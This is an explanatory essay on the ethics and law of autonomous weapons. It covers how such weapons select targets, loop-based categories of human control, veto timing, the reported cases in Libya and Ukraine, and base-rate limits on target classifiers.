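# The case against fully automated killing, and how much human involvement it requires

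## How a weapon selects and attacks a target, and what the law asks of the attacker

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war) both define it in nearly these words. Armed forces already use such weapons, typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). But armed forces are becoming more interested in weapons that roam, attack in swarms and strike a wider range of targets. One attraction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is that such weapons could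 operate where communications are poor or cut off by an enemy.

An autonomous weapon may kill someone without anyone having chosen that person, approved the strike or watched it happen. Many philosophers, lawyers and governments think such fully automated killing is unjustified and that a human being must be meaningfully involved. Their reasons differ considerably, and not all of them require the same kind of involvement. This section starts with an ordinary attack, in which people make the choices.

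### The steps of an attack

Armed forces prepare many attacks well in advance. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes NATO's procedure as a series of filters. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that officers may consider. Intelligence staff propose targets and check the evidence on each, reviewers ask whether attacking it would be lawful, and a commander approves a ranked list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the same work has to be done in much less time. *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives a shorter sequence for these cases: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess the result.

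Suppose the target is a lorry carrying a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. In plain words, the attack goes like this:

1. **Find.** A sensor picks up a radar emission from a wooded hillside.
2. **Identify.** Analysts, or software, work out what is emitting and where it stands.
3. **Track.** The attackers keep hold of the lorry's position if it drives off.
4. **Select.** Out of everything they have found, they pick this lorry as the thing to attack.
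5. **Decide.** A commander with the authority to do so checks the choice against the law and the orders in force, and approves the strike.
6. **Strike.** The weapon hits the lorry.
7. **Assess.** The attackers find out whether the radar has gone silent, and what else they hit.

Software already does some of the work at every stage, though Sari knows of no system that automates the whole process of choosing targets. Most of this automation raises no particular moral worry; few people object to an autopilot, for example. The ICRC introduced the phrase *critical functions* in 2014 to separate the worrying kind from the rest, and the phrase now means selecting and attacking a target. The ICRC's 2015 definition of "selecting" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking the target, so the first five steps above all bear on it.

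Some governments in the talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would rather list "identify" as a separate function. Sari prefers a broad sense of "select" that includes identifying. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it performs all three functions by itself, a state can escape the definition by leaving a person nominally in charge of one.

### One radar, three weapons

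Now let three different weapons go after the same lorry.

The first is a remotely piloted drone. Its operator sees the lorry on a screen, checks that it is the right one, waits for a clear moment and fires. The operator decides which object the drone attacks, when and where, and can hold fire if a bus pulls up alongside.

The second weapon is an American guided missile, the AGM-88, known as HARM. The crew picks out a particular radar before launch, and the missile homes in on that radar's emissions. The electronics correct the flight path and the point of impact, but they don't choose the target. Under US policy, such a weapon is semi-autonomous because it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

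The third is the Harpy, a loitering munition built by Israel Aerospace Industries. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target and then strikes it. The crew sends the Harpy to an area marked out in advance, where it searches for active radars and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile ones. When a signal matches, it attacks without anyone confirming the choice. The ICRC calls such a stored description a *target profile*. A profile might consist of a radar signature, a shape, a heat pattern, or a speed and direction of travel.

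The drone, the missile and the Harpy could all destroy the same radar lorry. With the drone and the missile, a person chooses that particular lorry and the time and place of the attack. With the Harpy, a person chooses only a type of target and an area, and the weapon attacks whichever radar happens to be transmitting when it comes near. If the crew of an identical radar two valleys away had switched theirs on first, they would have died instead, and the people who launched the Harpy might never have known that there were two radars.

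People still wrote the profile, chose the area and launched the weapon, so the machine did not do everything. Sari argues that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon, because people set the category of target before the software looks for a member of it. In his view, the division of work between the operator and the system is what matters.

That division also depends on how a crew uses a weapon. If a crew fires a homing missile with looser settings that let its seeker lock on to any radar of a certain class within a search area, the missile acts more like the Harpy. In June 2026 the chair of the CCW expert group circulated a draft definition that is meant to draw the line at this point. It excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". It is hard to say how large a group can be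 and still count as specific, but the answer matters to anyone who wants to prohibit weapons on one side of the line and permit those on the other.

### Simple weapons can be autonomous, and clever ones need not be

How autonomous a weapon is, in this sense, depends on what it does without a person and has little to do with how sophisticated it is. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, long before the present wave of artificial intelligence (AI). It searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without input from the operator during the engagement.

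The landmine is simpler still. A person lays it and leaves, and somebody's footstep sets it off. The ICRC therefore classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees because a mine applies no criteria and compares no candidates, so it reacts to its victim without selecting anyone. The CCW expert group has treated mines as a matter for an older treaty. The ICRC's grouping is more useful for the moral question, because whoever lays a mine doesn't know who will die or when, which is also what troubles people about the Harpy. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons for this reason should also object to minefields or explain the difference.

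A system can also use a lot of AI without being an autonomous weapon. A drone may fly itself, avoid obstacles and keep a camera on a target that its operator has picked, but the ICRC would not count it as one, because a person selected the target. The definition excludes decision-support systems too, which propose or rank targets for a person who then decides. Israel's Habsora, for example, reportedly cross-checks sources of intelligence, such as whether a suspect telephone is at a given address, and suggests targets to analysts. Such software may influence a killing more than the electronics in a Phalanx do, and Sari grants that in some cases it leaves the person little to do except confirm. But it doesn't apply force, and at least one human decision comes between its output and a strike.

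### What the law asks

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the law described here is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate about autonomous weapons.

**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The radar lorry qualifies because of its nature, and will normally continue to qualify. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC contrasts such objects with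 a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a military objective only while the army is using it, but it looks the same before and after. People's protection can change too. Civilians lose it for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

Under the rule of **proportionality**, an attack that kills civilians can still be lawful. The rule prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. So it can be lawful to attack a lorry on an empty hillside but unlawful to attack the same lorry beside a crowded block of flats. The military advantage can also change. Destroying the radar may be worth a great deal an hour before an air raid and very little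 once the rest of the air defences have gone. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

**Precautions in attack** are the practical steps needed to follow the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not what they thought or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. The drone operator who holds fire because a bus has pulled up beside the lorry is taking a precaution. In the ICRC's view, an attacker may be obliged to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using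 it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. They can easily comply when using the drone or the missile, since someone has a particular lorry in view. With the Harpy, it is harder to say when anyone can comply. According to the ICRC, the crew must satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do this only if the area, the duration and the types of target are tightly limited.

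Sari doubts that verification at launch can be enough. He reads the duty to verify as applying to the specific object about to be hit. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. If he is right, nobody can complete the verification at launch, and the software has to do part of what the treaty requires.

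### Liability to be killed

Under the law, whether a soldier may attack a person depends largely on what group the person belongs to and what he is doing. Moral philosophers also consider whether a person is *liable to be killed*, meaning that, because of something he has done, killing him would not wrong him. Suppose a gunman holding a hostage in front of him is shooting into a crowd, and a bystander can stop the gunman only by killing him. The gunman is liable because he has forfeited, for the time being, his claim not to be killed. A shot that killed them both might be justified if it saved enough lives, but it would still wrong the hostage, who is not liable.

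Liability and lawfulness can come apart. A conscript defending his village against an unprovoked invasion is a lawful target for the invading army. Some philosophers deny that he is morally liable, since he threatens only people who have no business being there. Others hold that anyone who takes up arms in a war has accepted the risk of attack and gives up the same claim, whichever side he is on. (Lawyers also use the words "liable to attack", but they mean only that the law permits the attack.)

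### The argument in general form

Suppose the crew of the radar lorry are lawful targets and liable to be killed, and no civilian is nearby. The drone operator may kill them, but may the Harpy? If only the Harpy's killing is wrong, the wrong must lie in how it kills them, because everything else is equal. Restricting autonomous weapons to objects doesn't avoid the question, because a Harpy whose profile describes a radar can still kill the people in the lorry.

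The case against fully automated killing can take many forms, and most of them fit one pattern:

1. Killing a person is justified only if some condition X is met.
2. X can be met only if a human being is involved in the killing in a certain way.
3. In fully automated killing, no human being is involved in that way.
4. Therefore, fully automated killing is not justified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them, and which one is weakest depends on what X is. If X is that the attacker has reliably established that the victim is a lawful target, the second premise is partly a claim about sensors and software, and a good enough machine would make it false. If X is that somebody can fairly answer for the death, better sensors make much less difference. The choice of X also determines how much human involvement the argument requires. One condition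 might require a person to approve each strike seconds beforehand, while careful limits set the day before might satisfy another.

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. Someone loaded the library of radar signals, drew the boundary on the map and launched the Harpy. A defender of the weapon can accept that killing requires human involvement and argue that these actions meet the requirement.

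## The degrees of human involvement, from approving each strike to none

The crew of a Harpy prepares and launches the weapon, then has no part in what it hits. The crew is less involved than a drone operator, but still has some involvement. People who write about these weapons usually describe such differences by treating sensing, choosing and firing as a loop, and saying where a human stands in relation to it.

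### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons into three groups. A weapon with a *human in the loop* attacks only after a person has selected or approved the target, as with a remotely piloted drone. A weapon with a *human on the loop* selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a *human out of the loop* also selects and attacks targets by itself, but nobody supervises it or can stop the attack.

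The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not sharp. Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. Swarms are its main worry here. In tests in August 2012, a single operator commanded a group of drones with a laptop and a military radio, and many experts found it implausible that one person could oversee dozens or hundreds of them. Even if the drones themselves are the same, at some swarm size the operator can only watch them and no longer supervises them.

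"Out of the loop" describes what happens after activation, so people may still do a great deal of work beforehand. The Harpy's crew decides to activate it within limits on target type, area and time that people set in advance, a decision called *prior authorisation*. A Harpy launched within tight limits gets the same loop label as one launched with hardly any.

### The American categories and Sharkey's levels

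American policy classifies these weapons differently. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones such as HARM, which engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The autonomous category includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override, so a weapon that an American document calls autonomous may still have someone watching it.

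Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched these categories to the loop labels, semi-autonomous with "in" and operator-supervised with "on". But it described semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific targets or types of targets" that an operator has selected. The 2023 directive rules out that reading. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. This difference determines how to classify the Harpy. Its crew selects types of radar, so it would be semi-autonomous if selecting a type were enough.

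The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, describes five levels of human control, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects one target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the program selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes the attack within a limited time. At level 5, the program attacks without human involvement.

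The closest matches between the schemes are these:

| What happens | Human Rights Watch | US Department of Defense | Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person studies a target, then attacks | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Level 1 |
| Software lists targets, a person chooses | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Level 2 |
| Software selects a target, a person approves | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Level 3 |
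| The weapon attacks unless a person stops it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Level 4 |
| The weapon attacks and nobody can stop it | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Level 5 |

Sharkey thinks level 1 is ideal and level 2 could be acceptable if people have the time and attention to think about each target. He rejects the other three. He objects to level 3 because people tend to accept what a computer recommends (automation bias). He therefore finds only some of the control that Human Rights Watch calls "in the loop" acceptable, and a weapon can fail his test even if a person approves every strike.

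Levels 2 and 3 may not differ much in practice. Sharkey himself warns that people may take the top item on a ranked list, in which case a list of ten targets works much like a single recommendation.

### A missile that homes on a target somebody picked

The schemes classify an ordinary weapon differently. Suppose a pilot picks out one tank and fires a missile that steers itself to the tank and can't be recalled after launch.

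The missile is semi-autonomous under the US Department of Defense's definitions, as HARM is. It has a human in the loop under the definitions in *Losing Humanity*, because it delivers force only on a human command. It fits Sharkey's scale badly. A person deliberated about the target, as level 1 requires, but level 1 also requires a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack, which the missile lacks. Levels 2 to 5 don't fit either, because in all of them a program supplies the target.

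An encyclopedia entry called *Warfare* (2026) gives a self-aiming rifle as an example of an on-the-loop weapon. The rifle may decide when to shoot, but it works only once a person has selected the target. By that standard, our missile might also be on the loop. The entry also treats "on the loop" and "semi-autonomous" as the same thing, whereas in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "semi-autonomous" roughly corresponds to "in the loop". People who agree on every fact about a missile could therefore still label it differently.

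They disagree because the labels mix up who chooses the target with who controls the weapon after that. The pilot has complete control over the choice of the missile's target but cannot control the missile after launch. With a well-supervised ship's gun, a machine chooses the target, but a person can stop it. The gun therefore ranks as more autonomous than the missile, even though its operator can still prevent a mistake after the target has been chosen.

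With some missiles, it is uncertain whether a person has even chosen the target. The crew fires a "lock-on-after-launch" missile before its seeker has found a target. The US Department of Defense still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile.

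### Guns and interceptors

Systems that shoot down missiles and rockets have to act within seconds, so they leave people little to do. Human Rights Watch wrote that human involvement in systems such as the Phalanx, "when it exists at all", consists of accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets and shells. As Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, the system sends an operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a threat, and the operator must immediately decide whether to fire. Under that formal procedure, a human is in the loop, and the system is at level 3 on Sharkey's scale. *Warfare* nevertheless classifies both Iron Dome and the Phalanx as out of the loop based on what a person can realistically contribute, arguing that a person's ability to monitor and react is far weaker than the machine's.

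Even the formal procedure can be hard to establish. For C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, a US Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch says that a human operator certifies the target after the system detects it, which sounds like approval. But the military analyst Peter W. Singer described the operator as having only a veto, with half a second to use it. For Germany's Mantis, which defends bases against incoming projectiles, the sources agreed that an operator monitors the system but left unclear whether the operator could override it.

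Human Rights Watch did not want to ban any of these systems. It preferred to call them *automatic*, because they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and to keep "autonomous" for machines that operate in open, unstructured ones. The distinction has some merit, since a gun that fires only at fast objects flying towards a ship has few opportunities to kill a bystander. But it concerns where a weapon operates and what it shoots at, so it does not show that a person has more control over a Phalanx than over a Harpy.

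The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun. In 2010, South Korea installed some for testing along the Demilitarized Zone, which separates it from North Korea. Heat and motion sensors detect a person up to two miles away by day and alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person through the machine and decide whether to fire. Human Rights Watch reported that the gun couldn't fire without a human command, but also quoted a report in the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that the gun has an automatic mode in which it can make the decision. The manufacturer denied in 2010 that the gun could fire automatically.

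If the automatic mode exists, the gun moves from "in" to "out of the loop" when somebody changes a setting. Human involvement in other weapons also depends on how they are used. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A weapon's capabilities therefore determine only the least human involvement it might have. The actual amount depends on the orders its users follow, which armies rarely publish.

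### Ukraine's drones and the last stretch

The homing-missile puzzle now comes up routinely in the war in Ukraine. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just as the drone nears its target. With software that steers the last stretch by itself, the drone can still hit the target. According to the war-reporting site Trench Art, Ukraine's short-range explosive drones began getting this software on a large scale in 2025, and its fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed in 2026.

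Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's account of how the drones navigate and identify targets. Onboard cameras compare roads, rivers and contours with stored satellite images so the drone can find its way without satellite navigation. For the final approach, the drone switches from manual guidance to autonomous control, and software analyses live video to identify military equipment.

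The moral description of such a strike depends on what the software is looking for. If the pilot has marked one lorry on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, a person chose the target and the drone resembles a homing missile. If the pilot flies the drone to a road and the software picks out something that looks like a military lorry, the software chose the target and the drone resembles a Harpy. From outside, both look like a drone completing the strike on its own, and the phrase "terminal guidance" can cover either.

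Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, fell between the two. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software. The software may therefore have influenced which aircraft within a group each drone attacked.

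Ukrainian systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets independently, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. The latest report suggests greater autonomy. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes's own reference work describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

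Janes had a single unnamed source, and "guidance and targeting" has the same ambiguity as before, so the report is not evidence of thousands of strikes in which no person chose the target. But if no person chose the target in even a modest share of them, the older descriptions of what Ukrainian drones typically do are out of date.

Russia may have gone as far. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly detect, select and attack targets with no operator control. This account of the weapon's capabilities comes from Ukrainian intelligence and doesn't establish how Russian crews have used it.

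### What the Kargu-2 did in Libya

People often cite an episode in Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon killed someone. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, reported that Turkey had supplied it to forces fighting for the government in Tripoli. In 2020 those forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's army.

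In the passage that drew attention, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability. In the next paragraph, the Panel described retreating units as continually harassed by both kinds of weapon.

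So the Panel asserted that autonomous weapons took part in the fighting. It did not describe any particular attack by a Kargu-2, say whether an operator had picked a Kargu-2's target, or report that the weapon had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" in the passage are losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. Because the passage refers to armed drones *or* autonomous weapons, a reader cannot tell which struck which convoy.

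The missing data link doesn't settle the matter either. Once an operator has marked a vehicle, a drone can fly the last stretch towards it without a link, as many in Ukraine do. "Find" suggests that the weapon searched for its own targets, but the word describes a capability, not what the weapon did in the battle. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied the weapon had that capability, though STM had an interest in denying it. The public evidence supports only the claim that a weapon that may have been able to choose its own targets was present at a battle in which people died.

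In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu noted that the Panel did not say for certain that unsupervised weapons had killed anyone. He thought the search for a first victim was misguided in any case, and that it was more important to ask whether the drones could comply with the law and whether their users had employed them lawfully. That may be right for a lawyer, but whether a person chose the victims matters a good deal to anyone who thinks a person must choose each one.

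A newer claim is more explicit but has less evidence behind it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses the claim and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The same article describes Ukraine as prohibiting AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's account of its long-range drones.

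Better evidence may never appear. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator log or video feed. Wreckage can show what kind of drone exploded, but usually not who or what chose the victim. We should therefore expect little proof of Kokhanovskyy's account, whether or not it is true.

### Limits set in advance

All three schemes give the same label to any two weapons that are out of the loop, even if one is far more predictable than the other. For example, one imaginary weapon carries a single warhead and may attack only ships' radars, inside a five-kilometre square of open sea, for twenty minutes. Another is a container of two hundred small drones that may attack anyone carrying a rifle, anywhere in a city, for three days. An officer launching them could foresee almost everything the first might do but very little of what the second might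 do.

At least five things vary besides a person's place in the loop.

**Target type** matters because some descriptions identify lawful targets much more reliably than others. A naval radar signature rarely belongs to a civilian, but a man with a rifle might be a farmer rather than a fighter.

**Area** matters because it determines who else could be nearby. Nasu argues that commanders can do much of what the law requires without watching each strike if they confine a weapon to places where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep civilians out.

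**Duration** matters because the facts behind a decision become outdated. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. May the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, on the assumption that these belonged to the formation? The commander chose a specific group, but the drones may find a tank that was never part of it.

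**The number of attacks** covered by one authorisation affects how much thought a person can give to each. A commander can approve one strike or two hundred in a single decision, but with two hundred, each death gets a much smaller share of the commander's attention.

People can act on new information only if they can still recall or stop the weapon. A Phalanx crew can switch the gun off, but a drone pilot can't intervene after jamming cuts the link, even if the pilot chose the target.

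Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), a lawyer and a philosopher, conclude that no single level of control suits every weapon and every use. They start from a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels and propose if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place, and how the weapon will perform its task, and the "then" part gives the kind of human control that the law would require. Under such rules, the same drone might need a person to approve every strike over a town but not over open sea.

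People who agree on all five of these variables still disagree about whether tight limits can fully make up for the lack of a person at the final step. Area and duration should matter a lot to someone who worries about mistakes, but restricting a weapon to a smaller area of sea will not satisfy someone who thinks that no machine may choose a human victim, if there are sailors in that area.

### When a veto is real

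The power to stop an attack is worth having only if a person can use it in time. The person must notice what the weapon is about to do, judge whether it is a mistake, and act. So a veto can be real only if

*time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time before impact.*

The period starts when the operator could first see what the weapon has selected and ends at impact, or at launch if nobody can recall the munition after that. Ending at launch shortens the period, which makes the condition harder to meet.

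Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a defensive system reports an incoming rocket and will destroy it unless the operator intervenes within 15 seconds. If the operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to check whether the object is a rocket or a friendly aircraft, and 1 to press the button, the operator can veto the strike with 4 seconds to spare. If the picture is confusing and the check takes 12 seconds, the total is 15 and the operator is too late. Sharkey cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen, as an example of what happens when people must veto quickly.

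Now suppose that a swarm makes 40 attacks a minute, or one every 1.5 seconds, and that each attack still gives the operator 15 seconds' warning. Each attack passes the test on its own, because the operator needs only 11 seconds to deal with it. However, seven more alerts arrive while the operator deals with the first. The operator can't start on the second attack until 11 seconds after the first alert and would finish at 22 seconds, but that attack lands at 16.5 seconds.

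With these numbers, one person can examine at most five attacks a minute, and the other 35 go unexamined. Eight operators, each working without a pause, would be needed to keep up. A supervised swarm therefore also requires that the time needed per attack, divided by the number of operators, be no longer than the gap between attacks. Its makers could truthfully advertise a 15-second veto on every strike even though a lone operator could use it on only one in eight.

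An operator's power to stop the whole swarm with one command is worth having, but it doesn't replace examining each attack. If the operator sees a wrong strike and takes 11 seconds to stop the swarm, seven more strikes land in the meantime. The US Department of Defense seems to have this sort of power in mind, since it defines operator-supervised weapons as letting operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition allows for some damage before the operator intervenes. Stopping the swarm therefore protects the people it would have attacked later, but not the first victim.

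C-RAM seems to do poorly by this standard. If Singer was right that its operator had half a second, the operator could press a button in response to a light but hardly had time to form an opinion.

The same arithmetic applies when a person must approve a strike, but running out of time then stops the attack, whereas under a veto it lets the attack go ahead. Sharkey objects to level 4 partly for this reason, because the law presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian, and a weapon that fires unless somebody objects reverses that presumption. With an interceptor, however, failing to fire can also harm people, because the rocket lands if Iron Dome's operator hesitates for too long. Designers therefore have a respectable reason to prefer a veto when a system shoots only at rockets, but a much weaker one when it shoots at people who pose no immediate threat.

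A veto can pass the test and still be ineffective, because the operator also needs to see enough to recognise a mistake, have a working link, and be willing to overrule the machine. A veto that fails the test is ineffective because the operator has too little time, and better training and greater conscientiousness can help only by making the operator faster.

### What the word "loop" hides

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people should use the loop metaphor much more sparingly. They think the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public that a system is safe without telling anyone what the human does. The paper, whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", is about AI decision systems in general, in fields such as health care and finance.

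They trace part of the trouble to two meanings of "loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, the loop was a physical circuit in which a sensor sent information to a controller, and the controller sent instructions to a motor. An engineer could extend the circuit to run through a person, who received the information and gave the instructions. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means only telling them what is going on, and they will probably not have to do anything. Someone in the loop in the everyday sense can easily be mistaken for someone in control.

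Wilson and colleagues also object that most decision systems contain no loop, because information goes in, a decision comes out, and nothing feeds back to the start. This objection applies less to weapons. A Phalanx tracks its target, fires, and checks whether it has hit, which is a control loop in the original sense. The objection applies better to decision-support software such as Habsora, which suggests targets to analysts.

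Confusing being informed with being in control is a serious problem for weapons, though. Mantis had an operator who monitored it, but outsiders could not tell whether that person was able to stop it. Armies and manufacturers also have an incentive not to clear up such doubts. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person, even one with little to do, can take a system outside the rules. A ban on weapons that select targets without human intervention would create the same incentive to add a person with little to do.

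They replace the label with questions about who is involved, where those people are, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. These are good questions to ask an army too. For example, a drone pilot in Ukraine might mark a lorry on a screen a few seconds before jamming cuts the link. There is certainly a human in the loop, but the pilot saw the lorry only briefly, through a small camera, from many kilometres away. If a family climbs out after the picture has gone, the pilot won't know and can't turn the drone aside.

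## Whether a machine can tell whom it may lawfully attack

One of the most common objections to autonomous weapons is that they cannot comply with the law of war, particularly the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. When nobody supervises a weapon, its software has to make any check that depends on what the weapon finds after launch. According to the objection, no software can make those checks well enough, so attacks that depend on them are unlawful.

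Campaigners still make this argument. In a joint statement of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots listed unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks among the risks of autonomous weapons. The United States has told the CCW expert group that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Both could be right, because the law can apply fully to a weapon that cannot meet its requirements.

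### Surrender, wounds and taking part in the fighting

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, points out that the Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The example fits proportionality better than distinction, because a military radar on a school roof is still a military radar. Under either principle, the Harpy's users would need to know where the radar is mounted.

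Sharkey thinks robots lack three things that the principle of distinction requires: sensors and vision software that can separate fighters from civilians and the wounded, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to understand what is going on. The second point has weakened the most over time. Additional Protocol I does define civilians only negatively, as people who are not combatants, but programmers no longer need to write a definition, because a modern classifier learns from labelled examples. But nobody can be sure which features the classifier relies on.

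Recognising surrender, for example, takes common sense. According to *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017), a weapon would have to read postures and gestures from any angle and in poor conditions, understand emotional expressions, and work out in real time whether somebody was faking. A soldier may drop his rifle because he is giving up, because he has been hit, or because he wants both hands for a grenade.

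It is harder still to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, by the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), summarises the three conditions in the ICRC's guidance. The act must be harmful enough to one side, it must cause the harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side at the other's expense. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe, and the movements look much the same. Sharkey's examples are insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. A person might understand either situation from a general knowledge of human life, but a weapon designed to look for rifles would detect only the rifles.

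### Rare fighters and common warships

Even a classifier with a low error rate can pick out mostly civilians. Suppose a weapon searches a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. Its classifier flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. It therefore flags 95 fighters, and 99 of the 9,900 civilians. The share of flagged people who are fighters is

*95 ÷ (95 + 99) ≈ 49%.*

Slightly more than half of the people flagged are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians adds about as many people as correctly flagging most of the fighters. The proportion of fighters in the population is called the *base rate*, and an advertised accuracy figure can hide its effect. This classifier correctly classifies 98.96% of the townspeople, slightly fewer than the 99% that a machine would get right if it never flagged anybody.

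Finding the last five fighters would raise the fighters' share only to about 50%. To raise it to 95%, the designers would have to cut the error rate among civilians from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

If the same classifier were fitted to a weapon that hunts warships in open sea, in waters that merchant shipping avoids, it might meet 900 enemy warships and 100 civilian ships over many patrols. If it flagged 855 of the warships and one civilian ship, 99.9% of the ships it flagged would be warships. The result is better because the weapon meets far fewer civilians, not because the software has improved.

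Being at sea isn't enough to produce this result. In a busy shipping lane with 100 warships among 10,000 vessels, the same error rates would again mean that 49% of the flagged ships were warships. In practice the error rate would probably be lower, because warships are easier to recognise than fighters. If the classifier mistook only one civilian ship in 10,000 for a warship, about 99% of the flagged ships would be warships, even in the shipping lane. The classifier would still need some way to tell that a warship had surrendered.

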